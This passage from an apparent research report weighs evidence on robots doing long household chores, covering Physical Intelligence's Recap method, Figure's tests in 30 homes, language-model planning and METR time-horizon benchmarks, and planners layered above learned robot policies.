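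In other runs, π∗0.6 assembled and labelled 59 chocolate boxes in a factory and folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home. Amin and colleagues say their tasks take 5 to 15 minutes, but folding 50 items in just over two hours works out to about two and a half minutes each. So even the most impressive all-day runs consist of many short or medium-length tasks.

### How π∗0.6 learns from practice

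Physical Intelligence calls its training method Recap. It is meant to reduce compounding error by letting the robot learn from situations that its own mistakes create. The training has five steps:

1. The team starts with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. It trains a value function to predict, from the camera images and the instruction, how many control steps remain until the task succeeds.
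2. The team uses the value function to judge each chunk of actions. If a chunk brought the robot sufficiently closer to success than expected, it gets the label "Advantage: positive". Otherwise it gets "Advantage: negative". The policy trains on both kinds and receives the label as part of its input.
3. For a particular job, such as folding laundry, the team trains the policy further on demonstrations of that job and labels them all positive.
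4. The robot tries the job. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes an expert takes over to correct a mistake, as in HG-DAgger. These corrections always count as positive.
5. The team retrains the value function on all the data for the job, relabels the robot's own actions and retrains the policy. It can then repeat steps 4 and 5.

When the finished policy controls the robot, its input always includes "Advantage: positive". The policy has learned both better and worse actions, and this label steers it towards the better ones.

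The advantage of a chunk is

advantage = reward during the chunk + value afterwards − value before

The robot loses one point for every step it takes and many points if it fails. Suppose the value function predicts that 200 steps remain, which is a value of −200. After a chunk of 50 steps, it predicts that 130 remain. The advantage is −50 − 130 + 200 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the second prediction were 170, the advantage would be −20.

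A value function helps the robot learn from mistakes whose effects appear later. A robot may grip a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, at the wrong angle and fail only when it tries to insert the basket into the machine. A good value function lowers its estimate at the moment of the bad grip, which lets training identify the grip as the mistake.

The value function learns from the final outcome of each attempt rather than from its own estimates for later situations. This avoids the long chain of updates that caused trouble for temporal-difference learning in Park and colleagues' simulations. But its estimates reflect how well the mixture of people and older policies that produced the data performed, not the best the robot could do. Amin and colleagues accept that temporal-difference learning might give better estimates, but found their simpler method highly reliable.

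### What practice improved

Practice more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and at folding the most varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Both figures compare the final policy with the one from step 3, before the robot had practised.

The final success rate was above 90% on every job except the varied laundry. Rivière and Denain give 95% for T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder items such as jeans. The paper's main text doesn't include the number of test attempts. Physical Intelligence also reports that espresso success more than doubled. With a final rate above 90%, failures would have fallen at least fivefold, so "roughly half" is the more cautious figure for the drop in failures.

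The robots needed far less practice than the game-playing systems did. For T-shirts, the team collected 300 attempts on four robots in each of two rounds, without corrections, and successes per hour rose by 50%. For box assembly, it collected 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round, then doubled in the second. The final policy folded and labelled about 90% of boxes within the ten-minute limit, and most failures happened because the robot ran out of time.

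The team also tested whether practice could remove one mistake. It laid a T-shirt on the table in a way that often made the earlier policy fold it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

The results depended on the learning method as well as the amount of experience. When the team gave the same data to two other RL methods, both did much worse than Recap and showed little or no improvement over the policy from step 3.

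These results support the part of the strict claim that relies on practice, but halving the failure rate only about doubles the number of jobs a robot can do in a row. People also had to reset the scene, judge the attempts and supply corrections. The team trained a separate version of the policy for each job and tested it in the setting where it had practised. The laundry result in a new home is encouraging, but it comes from a single run.

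### Working in unfamiliar homes

π0.5, the company's earlier model, had to cope with new homes from the start. Black and colleagues had it clean kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data, in runs of 10 to 15 minutes, and it chose its own subgoals. Rivière and Denain consider this the most complete demonstration of bedroom tidying they found, but say the robot often fails on its first try.

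π0.5 did almost as well in new homes as a version trained in the test homes, which suggests that unfamiliar surroundings were no longer its main problem. A robot that fails almost as often in homes it was trained in needs more reliable skills or better recovery from mistakes, not just training data from more homes.

Figure ran a larger test in September 2026. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, announced that it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its humanoid do chores there without any new training. The robot, running a model called Helix 2.5, tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels. Figure calls this "zero-shot", but only the homes and objects were new. Figure had made three policies from one base model and trained each on its own chore beforehand, according to PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026).

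An attempt to tidy a living room succeeded only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article from Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技. An attempt also failed if a person had to step in for safety. Figure used one fixed version of each policy and checked that the test objects had not appeared in the data for the three chores.

In a blind evaluation, Helix 2.5 succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) from the technology outlet 爱范儿. Chance alone could move that figure by about five percentage points either way. The uncertainty is probably somewhat larger because attempts in the same home share furniture and lighting.

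Figure also tested a model with the same architecture and data for the three chores, but without the pretraining. It succeeded only 9% of the time, though *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports 8%. The pretraining used Index, Figure's collection of recordings of human activity. More than 90,000 people contribute to Index each week, adding about 35 minutes of recordings every second. At that rate, Figure would reach Goldberg's 100,000 years of data in about 48 years.

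This comparison is some of the best company evidence for the strict claim because it measures finished chores instead of prediction error, and only the pretraining changed. Figure also found that performance rose steadily as it added Index data.

But the chores were fairly short. In Figure's footage, tidying took about a minute and a half and folding four towels took just over five minutes, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). The toys could also go into the basket in any order, and the robot could tell it hadn't finished if a toy was still on the floor. LADDER's end-to-end policy was much better at filling one bin in any order than at most other tasks with several objects. Helix 2.5's result is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle chores where it has to follow an order or remember what it has done.

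The 56% is also an average across three chores, and an average can hide a weak one, as it did with the dishwasher for Embo's robot. If tidying succeeded 56% of the time, the robot would have to get each of 14 toys into the basket about 96% of the time, including retries. If each chore independently succeeded 56% of the time, the robot would finish all three in a home 18% of the time.

Helix 2.5 did about as well in the 30 homes as its predecessor, Helix 02, did at a single site where Figure had collected training data, and it needed only half as much data for each chore. Pretraining therefore replaced data from the site itself, which matters a great deal for selling robots to households. This made the robot more adaptable, but it still failed about as often as Helix 02 had at its training site.

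### Memory and planning in the 2026 models

A robot that cleans a whole kitchen needs more memory than one that picks up toys. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain found no robot that could load a dishwasher, put things away and wipe the surfaces as one job. A month later, Physical Intelligence announced a memory system called MEM. In kitchen runs with MEM, a robot does much of this work, although it washes the dishes by hand.

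Besides a plain instruction, the company's later π0.7 model can take a detailed description of how to do the task and generated pictures of subgoals. It can follow instructions with several stages in unfamiliar places, including instructions that involve kitchen appliances. But if a separate model or a person supplies the pictures or breaks down the task, the robot's success supports only the loose claim.

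Physical Intelligence has also published results from partners that use its models at work, including Weave, which builds robots that fold laundry. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to the pretraining of π0.6, people intervened half as often per load, and the robot had 42% fewer runs of repeated missed grasps. The scale on the company's chart of interventions goes up to 20 per load, which suggests the robots still relied on people quite often.

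Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 series, released in July 2026, uses a reasoning model to plan and a separate VLA to turn the plan into movements, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) says the reasoning model can understand video, manage tasks and coordinate several robots. This report classes the reasoning model as an orchestrator, so its successes are relevant to the loose claim.

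Google DeepMind says the series can automate chores with hundreds of steps. Without retries, a robot with a 99% chance of completing each step would finish a 200-step chore only 13% of the time.

Outside researchers can test the planner more easily than the whole system. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes* reports that Google DeepMind (2026) offers the reasoning model through a programming interface, but developers have to join a waiting list for the VLA.

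### What a video can establish

In a four-minute video, a robot running Helix 02 unloads and reloads a dishwasher. The Decoder counts 61 consecutive actions without human intervention, but notes that Figure gives no error rates. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the policy receives readings from fingertip touch sensors as well as camera images. It therefore has some of the information that Brooks thinks robots lack.

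One genuine success shows that the robot's body, sensors and policy are good enough to complete the task, so it can refute a claim that learned policies can't do such things at all. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* refutes that claim for teamwork. It shows two humanoids opening doors, hanging up clothes and making a bed together in under two minutes, using one learned policy and no central planner.

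A video of one successful run doesn't show how many other attempts failed. If each of the 61 dishwasher actions succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would finish the whole sequence in 54% of attempts. At 95% per action, it would finish in only 4%, but a company that filmed 23 attempts could still expect to record one complete run.

Adcock posted four hours of footage from the 30 homes. That much footage helps, but the count of successes and failures is better evidence, because the video probably leaves out most of the 420 attempts. Even if each attempt lasted only 90 seconds, together they would take ten and a half hours.

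| Trial | Length of one task | Attempts | Success | Human help | New place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DYNA-1, napkins | Under 2 minutes | Over 850 | 99.4% | None in 24 hours | Not stated |
| π∗0.6, espresso | 5 to 15 minutes | Not in the paper's main text | Over 90% | Resets, and corrections during training | No |
| Helix 02, dishwasher | 4 minutes | One shown | Not published | None in the video | No |
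| Helix 2.5, three chores | About 1.5 to 5 minutes in the footage | 420 | 56% | Safety interventions counted as failures | Yes, 30 homes |

Success falls from the first row to the last, even though the Helix 2.5 chores take less time than making espresso. The variety of places and objects seems to matter at least as much as task length, although the robots and rules also differ.

### Tests that companies don't control

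*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) lets many laboratories test policies on real robots. Volunteers choose the tasks and scenes, run two or more policies and record which did better, so a developer can't tune a policy to a known test or leave out its failures. A snapshot of the data from 17 July 2026 contains 10,783 attempts from 3,883 sessions (Claru, *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot*, 2026).

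RoboArena ranks policies by Elo score, a rating from chess that rises with wins and falls with losses. A policy can beat a rival by failing less badly, so the score doesn't measure how often it finishes a task. The snapshot also includes task success scores, which are more useful for judging reliability.

Some volunteers didn't complete all the evaluations they were assigned for the ranking, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* in the robotics newsletter itcanthink. The leaderboard now marks policies with few results. One of them, from the Chinese start-up Spirit, was competing for first place at the time.

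RoboArena can't confirm most of the company results. To test a policy, a laboratory needs a copy of it and a robot that can run it, and Figure built Helix for its own humanoid. RoboArena's overall ranking also doesn't show how success changes with task length, because volunteers choose different tasks.

NVIDIA runs a simulated benchmark called RoboLab, whose rankings correlate strongly with RoboArena's. π0-FAST, a variant of π0, ranks 18th on RoboLab. It succeeded in 23.3%, 8.8% and 6.4% of attempts on three sets of tests, far below the 90% that π∗0.6 reached at making espresso. π0-FAST is an older model, and success rates in simulation may not match those on real robots. Physical Intelligence also trained π∗0.6 on the same task and in the same setting used to test it, an advantage that a general-purpose policy doesn't have when a stranger chooses the task.

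## What language models show about long tasks

Researchers can test a language model on thousands of long tasks without resetting physical objects after each one, so they have studied the effect of task length in much more detail with language models than with robots. Many robot systems also use a language model to choose the next step, and its planning ability limits what those systems can do. Language models are also the main precedent for the strict claim.

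### The claim that language models cannot plan

In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published PlanBench, a set of planning problems for language models. Many of the problems come from Blocksworld, where the aim is to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Some versions replace the names of objects and actions with meaningless ones, which doesn't affect a conventional planning program but removes any help a language model gets from familiar words. Early models were unreliable on the ordinary problems and failed almost all of the renamed ones.

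In a 2024 paper, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models cannot plan on their own but can help by suggesting plans for outside programs to check. If those programs have to be conventional software, even the loose claim fails.

Newer models do much better on PlanBench. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) covers four of its problem sets, two of them disguised. Without help, Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved an average of 97%, GPT-5 mini 76.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 74.7%. Adding a system of agents that works with a formal planning language raised GPT-5 mini to 91.6% but made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Flash. These two results fit Sutton's view, which implies that added structure should help less as models improve. GPT-5.4 is an exception, because it is newer than GPT-5 mini and still did much better with the added system.

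PlanBench is also fairly easy. Its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, and each can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains, gave the models no tools, and checked every plan with a separate program. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem.

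| System | Ordinary problems solved | Disguised problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes recognised a disguised domain from its structure, which might have helped it recall similar problems. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved 134 disguised problems and 141 ordinary ones. Recall therefore cannot explain most of its success, and the general claim that language models cannot plan is out of date.

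Results still varied a lot by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about making and serving snacks, while the best planner solved 31. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the model solved 15 and the best planner solved 22. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, so one careless move can make a Sokoban problem unsolvable. Irreversible moves probably don't fully explain the model's weaker results, because it also did worse than the planners at scheduling lifts.

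These tests make planning easier than it is for a robot in one important respect, because the model receives a complete description of every object and of what each action requires and changes. A robot has to work out from its cameras whether a cupboard is empty, and an action such as "put the plate in the rack" may not have the expected result.

The tests also accept any valid plan, however long. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks. Each extra move would give a robot another chance to drop something. If each move succeeds 98% of the time, a 20-move plan works in 67% of attempts and a 30-move plan in 55%. Conventional planners are still much better at finding the shortest plan, according to Corrêa and colleagues, and they typically solve problems within seconds on a single processor core.

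### Carrying out a known plan

A model with a good plan can still make mistakes when following it. Sinha and colleagues measured these mistakes with their running-total test, in which the model adds the number assigned to one more word each turn.

The team tested models with between 4 billion and 32 billion weights and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge or planning. Taking a majority vote among several answers from the same model did not bring a similar gain.

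This is encouraging for the strict claim, because larger models were better at execution itself. But errors also became more frequent as the task went on, and making the models larger only partly fixed that.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion weights were still almost perfect at turn 100. When some were wrong, the same models made more new mistakes, an effect the team calls self-conditioning. This may happen because language models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to contain more.

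Self-conditioning resembles the compounding error of a robot that imitates demonstrations, since in both cases a mistake puts the learner in a situation where it does worse. Self-conditioning is easier to fix, because deleting the earlier answers reduced the problem. A robot's mistakes also change its physical surroundings, so clearing its memory of dropping a plate would not remove the plate from the floor.

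Reasoning before each answer also kept earlier mistakes from making later answers worse. Qwen3 models trained with RL to reason first were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when the earlier answers were right. They may have learned to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation, or they may have paid less attention to their earlier answers. The first explanation would be more useful for robots, because it suggests that practice can teach a policy to work from a bad situation.

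Reasoning also increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, could do at most six with 80% accuracy, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, could do over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would make about one mistake in 10,000 additions.

The test is stricter than most chores in that it gives no credit for correcting a mistake, but it is also much simpler, with only one kind of action and one correct result. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks.

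### The length of software tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) starts from the observation that AI agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than performing the individual steps, which may also be true of robots.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, which mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. The curve has the form

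P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is called the 50% time horizon. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, measured by how long the tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

METR does not count a task as longer because it is repeated, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same rule, when DYNA-1 folded napkins for a day, it did a task of under two minutes 850 times.

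Language models' time horizons have grown exponentially. Sinha and colleagues cite a doubling time of seven months, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. Over two years, the first rate would make horizons about 11 times as long and the second 64 times as long.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered that forecast much too low. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too few tasks hard enough for it. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours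 were unreliable.

METR published an update on 20 November 2026 with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

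### What the time horizon leaves out

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

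The curve can also fit the data badly. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The model succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, but on none that take two to four hours, and those failures pulled the estimate down.

Difficulty also does not rise evenly with the time a task takes a person. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Length is an uneven measure of difficulty for robot tasks too, since SHARSA did worse at arranging eight cubes than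 at crossing a maze that took more steps.

A 50% success rate is also too low for most household jobs. If failures occurred at a constant rate throughout a task, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks.

But GPT-5 did not fail at a constant rate. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the mixed group. It would need a new ability or a different approach to complete the tasks it always failed.

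METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. They have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) reports that the horizons projected from METR's data at 80% success are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. These gaps are mainly evidence against extending the trend to other kinds of work, and household chores differ from METR's tasks even more than office work does.

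### Working out an unfamiliar game

Most of these tests specify the goal and what the model's actions do. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, places the agent in abstract, turn-based games without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal of each game by trying things. People can solve all of the games.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

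By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and became the first model to score 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The two setups differ mainly in memory. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for different amounts of reasoning.

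| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

GPT-6 Astra did better at the lowest setting with its reasoning preserved than at the highest setting with notes alone. The model and the games were the same, so a basic inability to solve the games did not cause the failures on the standard setup. The robot policies in LongBench also did badly when they lacked the relevant history. A low score on a long task can therefore underestimate what a model could do with better memory.

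Astra's notes are also relevant to LeCun's argument that agents need to predict the results of their actions. Astra recorded each game's rules there in its own compact notation and used those rules to plan several moves ahead. It had built a kind of world model while playing, without a separate module for that purpose. At maximum effort on the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Learning from so few attempts would be very valuable for a robot, whose attempts are slow and can cause damage.

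But the games are much more predictable than a kitchen. Nothing in them changes until the player moves, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. ARC Prize itself says the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

### Planning for a simulated body

Two earlier benchmarks tested language models as planners for simulated robots. One of them, Embodied Agent Interface (Manling Li and colleagues, 2024), tests four abilities separately: interpreting a goal, dividing it into subgoals, choosing a sequence of actions and predicting what each action changes. It also classifies mistakes, such as naming an object that doesn't exist or trying to take something from a closed cupboard.

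EmbodiedBench (Rui Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,128 tasks in four simulated environments to test models that can process images. In some tasks, the model chooses from ready-made skills, such as picking up an object. In others, it has to specify the movements itself. The models did much better on the tasks with ready-made skills. GPT-4o, the best model on the manipulation tasks, averaged only 28.9% on them.

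GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to current models. GPT-6 Astra completed 62.0% of LADDER's simulated tasks, though it was given exact distances and ready-made movements. It also far outscored a learned policy on 14 difficult BEHAVIOR tasks. Neither result shows that a language model can control a gripper at full speed.

### What carries over to a robot

The ability to break down an instruction carries over well to robots. A dish needs soap before rinsing whether the task is described in text or done in a kitchen, and LADDER's best models turned 93.1% of instructions into correct lists of placements. Replanning should carry over too, provided the robot can tell what went wrong. A language model told that the drying rack is full can suggest laying the plates on a towel, but better planning won't help if the camera image doesn't show that the rack is full.

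The way language models learned these skills is harder to copy with robots. According to Newsroom America, RL has driven gains in coding and maths, where a computer can check the answer. RL is harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as with many chores. Robots also get far fewer attempts than language models.

Retrying helps less with physical tasks than with programming because some physical errors can't be undone. A program that fails its tests can usually be restored to an earlier version in moments. Suppose a robot doing a chore succeeds in 90% of its tries at each step, fails harmlessly in 8% and causes permanent damage in 2%. Even with unlimited retries, it will complete each step only 97.8% of the time and a 30-step chore about 52% of the time. If all the failures were harmless, it would eventually finish every time. Better planning would help if it led the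 robot to avoid risky steps, but otherwise the robot needs better physical skills.

Reasoning before acting is also sometimes too slow for a robot. A language model can reason for ten seconds before answering, but π0.5 would send 500 motor commands in that time. A robot can pause beside a stack of plates while its planner runs, but if a plate starts to slip, a separate, faster policy has to respond, and touch sensors would help it detect the slip in time.

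Progress in language models is therefore strong evidence that scaled learning can produce good planners, but much weaker evidence that it will produce robots that carry out the physical steps reliably. LADDER's learned policies, for example, failed about 70% of the time even when given perfect subgoals and checks.

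## Robots with a planner above their learned skills

If language models plan well and robot policies move well, an obvious next step is to have a language model direct the policies. In LADDER, doing so more than doubled the learned policies' success rate, but the robots still failed most of the time. Other teams divide the work differently, either planning every movement before the robot starts or choosing each action after seeing the result of the last.

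*TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) includes a task that is enough to compare the designs. A robot arm must follow the instruction "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray". Two packets of these crackers lie among similar snacks, and a drinks can blocks the gripper from reaching the left one. The robot has to recognise the cracker packets, work out that each tray needs one, and move the can before picking up the left packet, although the can isn't in the instruction.

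### Planning every movement in advance

TiPToP is a modern form of task-and-motion planning, a classical method that describes a task in symbols and checks each step against the geometry of the scene. It handles the crackers in five stages:

1. A camera on the robot's wrist takes one stereo image. Ready-made networks estimate distances, propose grasps and outline the objects.
2. A vision-language model turns the instruction into symbolic facts that must be true at the end: On(left crackers, left tray) and On(right crackers, right tray).
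3. A symbolic planner lists sequences of actions that would make those facts true. Each action has preconditions and effects. Picking up a packet, for example, requires an empty gripper and leaves the gripper holding the packet.
4. For each sequence, the planner tries many grasps, placements and arm positions at once, and adjusts them until nothing collides and every object rests stably. Sequences that go straight for the left packet fail, because the can blocks every grasp. A longer sequence that moves the can first passes.
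5. The planner computes a collision-free path, and the arm follows it without looking again.

The planner found the step of moving the can by searching, without a rule about cans or a demonstration of moving one. But people had to define the symbols and actions it searches over. TiPToP originally had only the relation "On", so it couldn't represent a clean whiteboard. To add wiping, the team wrote two new symbols, a new action and a controller for the strokes, which took less than a day.

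### Choosing among learned skills

Another design uses learned skills for the movements and a language model to choose among the skills. In an early example, SayCan (Michael Ahn and colleagues, 2022), a language model estimated how useful each skill in a fixed library would be as the next step, and a value function estimated the skill's chance of working in the current situation. The robot carried out the skill with the highest product of the two estimates.

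For the crackers, the language model might give "pick up the left packet" a score of 0.6 and "pick up the can" a score of 0.2. If their chances of success are 0.1 and 0.9, multiplying each score by its chance gives 0.06 and 0.18, so the robot picks up the can. Unlike TiPToP, this method doesn't check whether the robot is putting the can somewhere it will get in the way later.

*BUMBLE* (2024) used a vision-language model to choose both a skill and its settings, and gave the model a record of earlier attempts so that it could choose differently after a failure. *Hi Robot* (2025) put a vision-language model above a VLA, which can attempt any short command rather than only those on a fixed list. The upper model interprets the request and issues commands such as "pick up the can", and the VLA turns them into movement.

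A planner can also interrupt a movement that is going wrong. In *VoLo* (Chen, Hadfield and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 divides a task into subgoals and sends them to π0.5, a learned policy that controls the arm. Every five seconds, Claude looks at a new image and decides whether to let π0.5 continue, move to the next subgoal or stop the arm. If π0.5 reaches for the wrong snack, Claude can reword the command, make a new plan or call a separate grasping tool. Even if the tool fails to grasp the snack, it can help by leaving the gripper close enough for π0.5 to pick it up.

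### One model for every movement

GPT-Policy, the best system in LADDER, has no learned robot policy. Cheng, Yi and colleagues (*In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents*, 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra tools that move the gripper to a chosen position and angle, or open and close it. To clear the can, Astra would move the gripper beside it, look at the new image, close the gripper and then choose where to lift the can. Conventional software works out the joint angles and rejects any target the arm can't get within a few millimetres of.

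Astra can learn from examples in its input without changing its weights. It never unscrewed a bottle cap without a demonstration, but it succeeded in two of three attempts when given a video of a robot doing it, and in all three when the video came with the robot's recorded actions. Three attempts are too few to measure reliability. Cheng and colleagues give conflicting results for reinserting a plug with the same help, with two successes in three attempts in their table but none in their text.

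In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), Astra directed a humanoid's library of skills, including walking, picking, placing and opening drawers. The robot first explored an unfamiliar kitchen, and Astra built a simulated copy of the room from the robot's recordings. In one demonstration, the robot gathered coffee bags and threw away spoiled cartons. In another, a person asked for medicine that was out of sight. The system used stored images to find the right drawer, and the robot opened it and handed the medicine over.

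Huh and colleagues ask whether a robot still needs a VLA between its reasoning model and its skills. Their two demonstrations show that a robot can do some varied chores without one, but they don't show how reliably. *HomeBody*'s skills are fairly simple. To open a drawer, the robot hooks the handle and walks backward, which is much easier than folding a shirt. *EmbodiedBrain* (2026) describes another humanoid guided by Astra, but its real-world test covered only finding places and returning to them.

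### Comparing robots with and without a planner

To isolate the effect of planning, a comparison should use the same skills and training data with and without the planner. Few comparisons come close to this. Two of the most useful involve LiLo-VLA, Yang and colleagues' system, which uses a motion planner to move between objects, and VLAs-as-Tools, from *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models*. Every result in the "alone" column is for the π0.5 policy.

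| Test | Policy alone | With planner | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiPToP, 28 scenes | 33% | 59% | TiPToP uses no learned policy and no robot data |
| VoLo, simulation, π0.5 as its only tool | 12.6% | 35.0% | None in the robot's skills |
| VoLo, simulation, all tools | 12.6% | 41.8% | Extra vision and grasping tools |
| LiLo-VLA, simulation | 28% | 69% | Exact object positions, a motion planner and a different VLA |
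| VLAs-as-Tools, three real tasks | 17% | 58% | Same demonstrations, but cut into short labelled segments |
| LIBERO-Long, ordinary planner added | 92.4% | 80.4% | None in the robot's skills |

VoLo's result with π0.5 as its only tool is good evidence that a planner can make an unchanged policy succeed more often. On a real arm, this version succeeded in 17 of 42 attempts, compared with 6 for π0.5 alone and 18 for the full system. But these tasks test understanding of things like recycling rules, arithmetic and chemistry more than the ability to carry out many steps. By *LADDER*'s count, they average only two object placements. π0.5's robot demonstrations required little chemistry, so part of the gain comes from the planner's general knowledge.

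The last row shows that a planner can also lower performance. This version of π0.5 had learned each LIBERO-Long task as one continuous sequence, and the planner interrupted it with short commands. VLAs-as-Tools fixed this by cutting demonstrations into segments, labelling each with a command and a type of action, such as "grasp" or "pull", and training a small set of extra weights for each type. With that training and a planner, success rose to 97.2%.

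The same team ran the closest thing to a fair test on a real robot arm. Both systems had the same 30 demonstrations, number of training steps and 20 starting layouts for each of three tasks.

| Real task | π0.5 | VLAs-as-Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Put two cubes into two bowls | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Stack two cubes, unstack them, then stack them the other way round | 1 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Rearrange three cubes and two bowls, in 24 skill calls | 5 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

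The gain is smallest on the longest task, where a difference of four successes in 20 could easily be chance. It is largest on the task in which the cubes return to their starting positions halfway through. The current image doesn't show π0.5 which half of that task it is in, but the planner keeps a record. A policy with memory might close much of that gap without a planner.

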